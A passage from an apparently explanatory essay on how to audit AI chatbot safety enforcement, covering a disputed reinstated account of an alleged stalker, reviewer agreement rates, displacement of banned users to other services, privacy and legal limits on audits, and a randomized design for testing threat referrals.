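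A disputed case shows why an audit should also check reversed suspensions. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a lawsuit over an account that OpenAI's automated system deactivated in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons". The complaint alleges that a human reviewer ruled the suspension a mistake the next day, although the chats named people the user was targeting. A judge later ordered that the account remain blocked. If the allegations are true, statistics based on OpenAI's own decisions would count the suspension as wrongful, when the error was restoring the account.

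Auditors should therefore judge cases without knowing the earlier decision, and at least two should review each case because they may often disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether responses in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Judging whether a user is dangerous may be harder, because a conversation shows only part of the person's situation.

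Individual disputes like this one show that errors can have serious consequences, but measuring the false-positive rate per account requires a random sample. Adults whom OpenAI's age-prediction system wrongly treats as teenagers can verify their age to correct the mistake. The number who do so would be a minimum estimate of these errors, because some adults may accept the restrictions or leave.

### Displacement, privacy and ethics

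A safeguard can reduce misuse on one service by moving it to another. Suppose bans stop 30 of every 100 harmful users from returning, but 20 of those 30 switch to a competitor's model or one they run themselves. The service would count 30 fewer harmful users, although only 10 had stopped. Misuse can also move within one service, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, where a banned user opened another account.

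Tracking people across services would give a better estimate, but it would require companies to share information about users who may have done nothing wrong. Even a company's review of its own records is contentious. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that workers at outside companies read ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. An audit could limit the intrusion by using a small random sample, removing names and letting reviewers work only inside the company's systems. But removing too much information would make some cases impossible to judge, because reviewers may need a real name to tell a threat from fiction.

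Companies also have legal reasons not to audit their services too closely or publish the results. Bond counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over harm involving chatbot users before the September Tumbler Ridge cases. An audit that found a missed threat could become evidence in a later lawsuit. Independent researchers with access to confidential records could publish error rates without identifying individual cases, though a court might still demand the records.

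A company could not ethically withhold referrals at random when it believes someone is in immediate danger, but it could randomly select half of the cases just below the referral threshold for an extra review by a threat-assessment expert. The company would refer anyone the expert considered dangerous, and no one would receive less protection than they do now. It could then compare how many credible threats came to light in each group, whether through the expert, a later flag or a police report.
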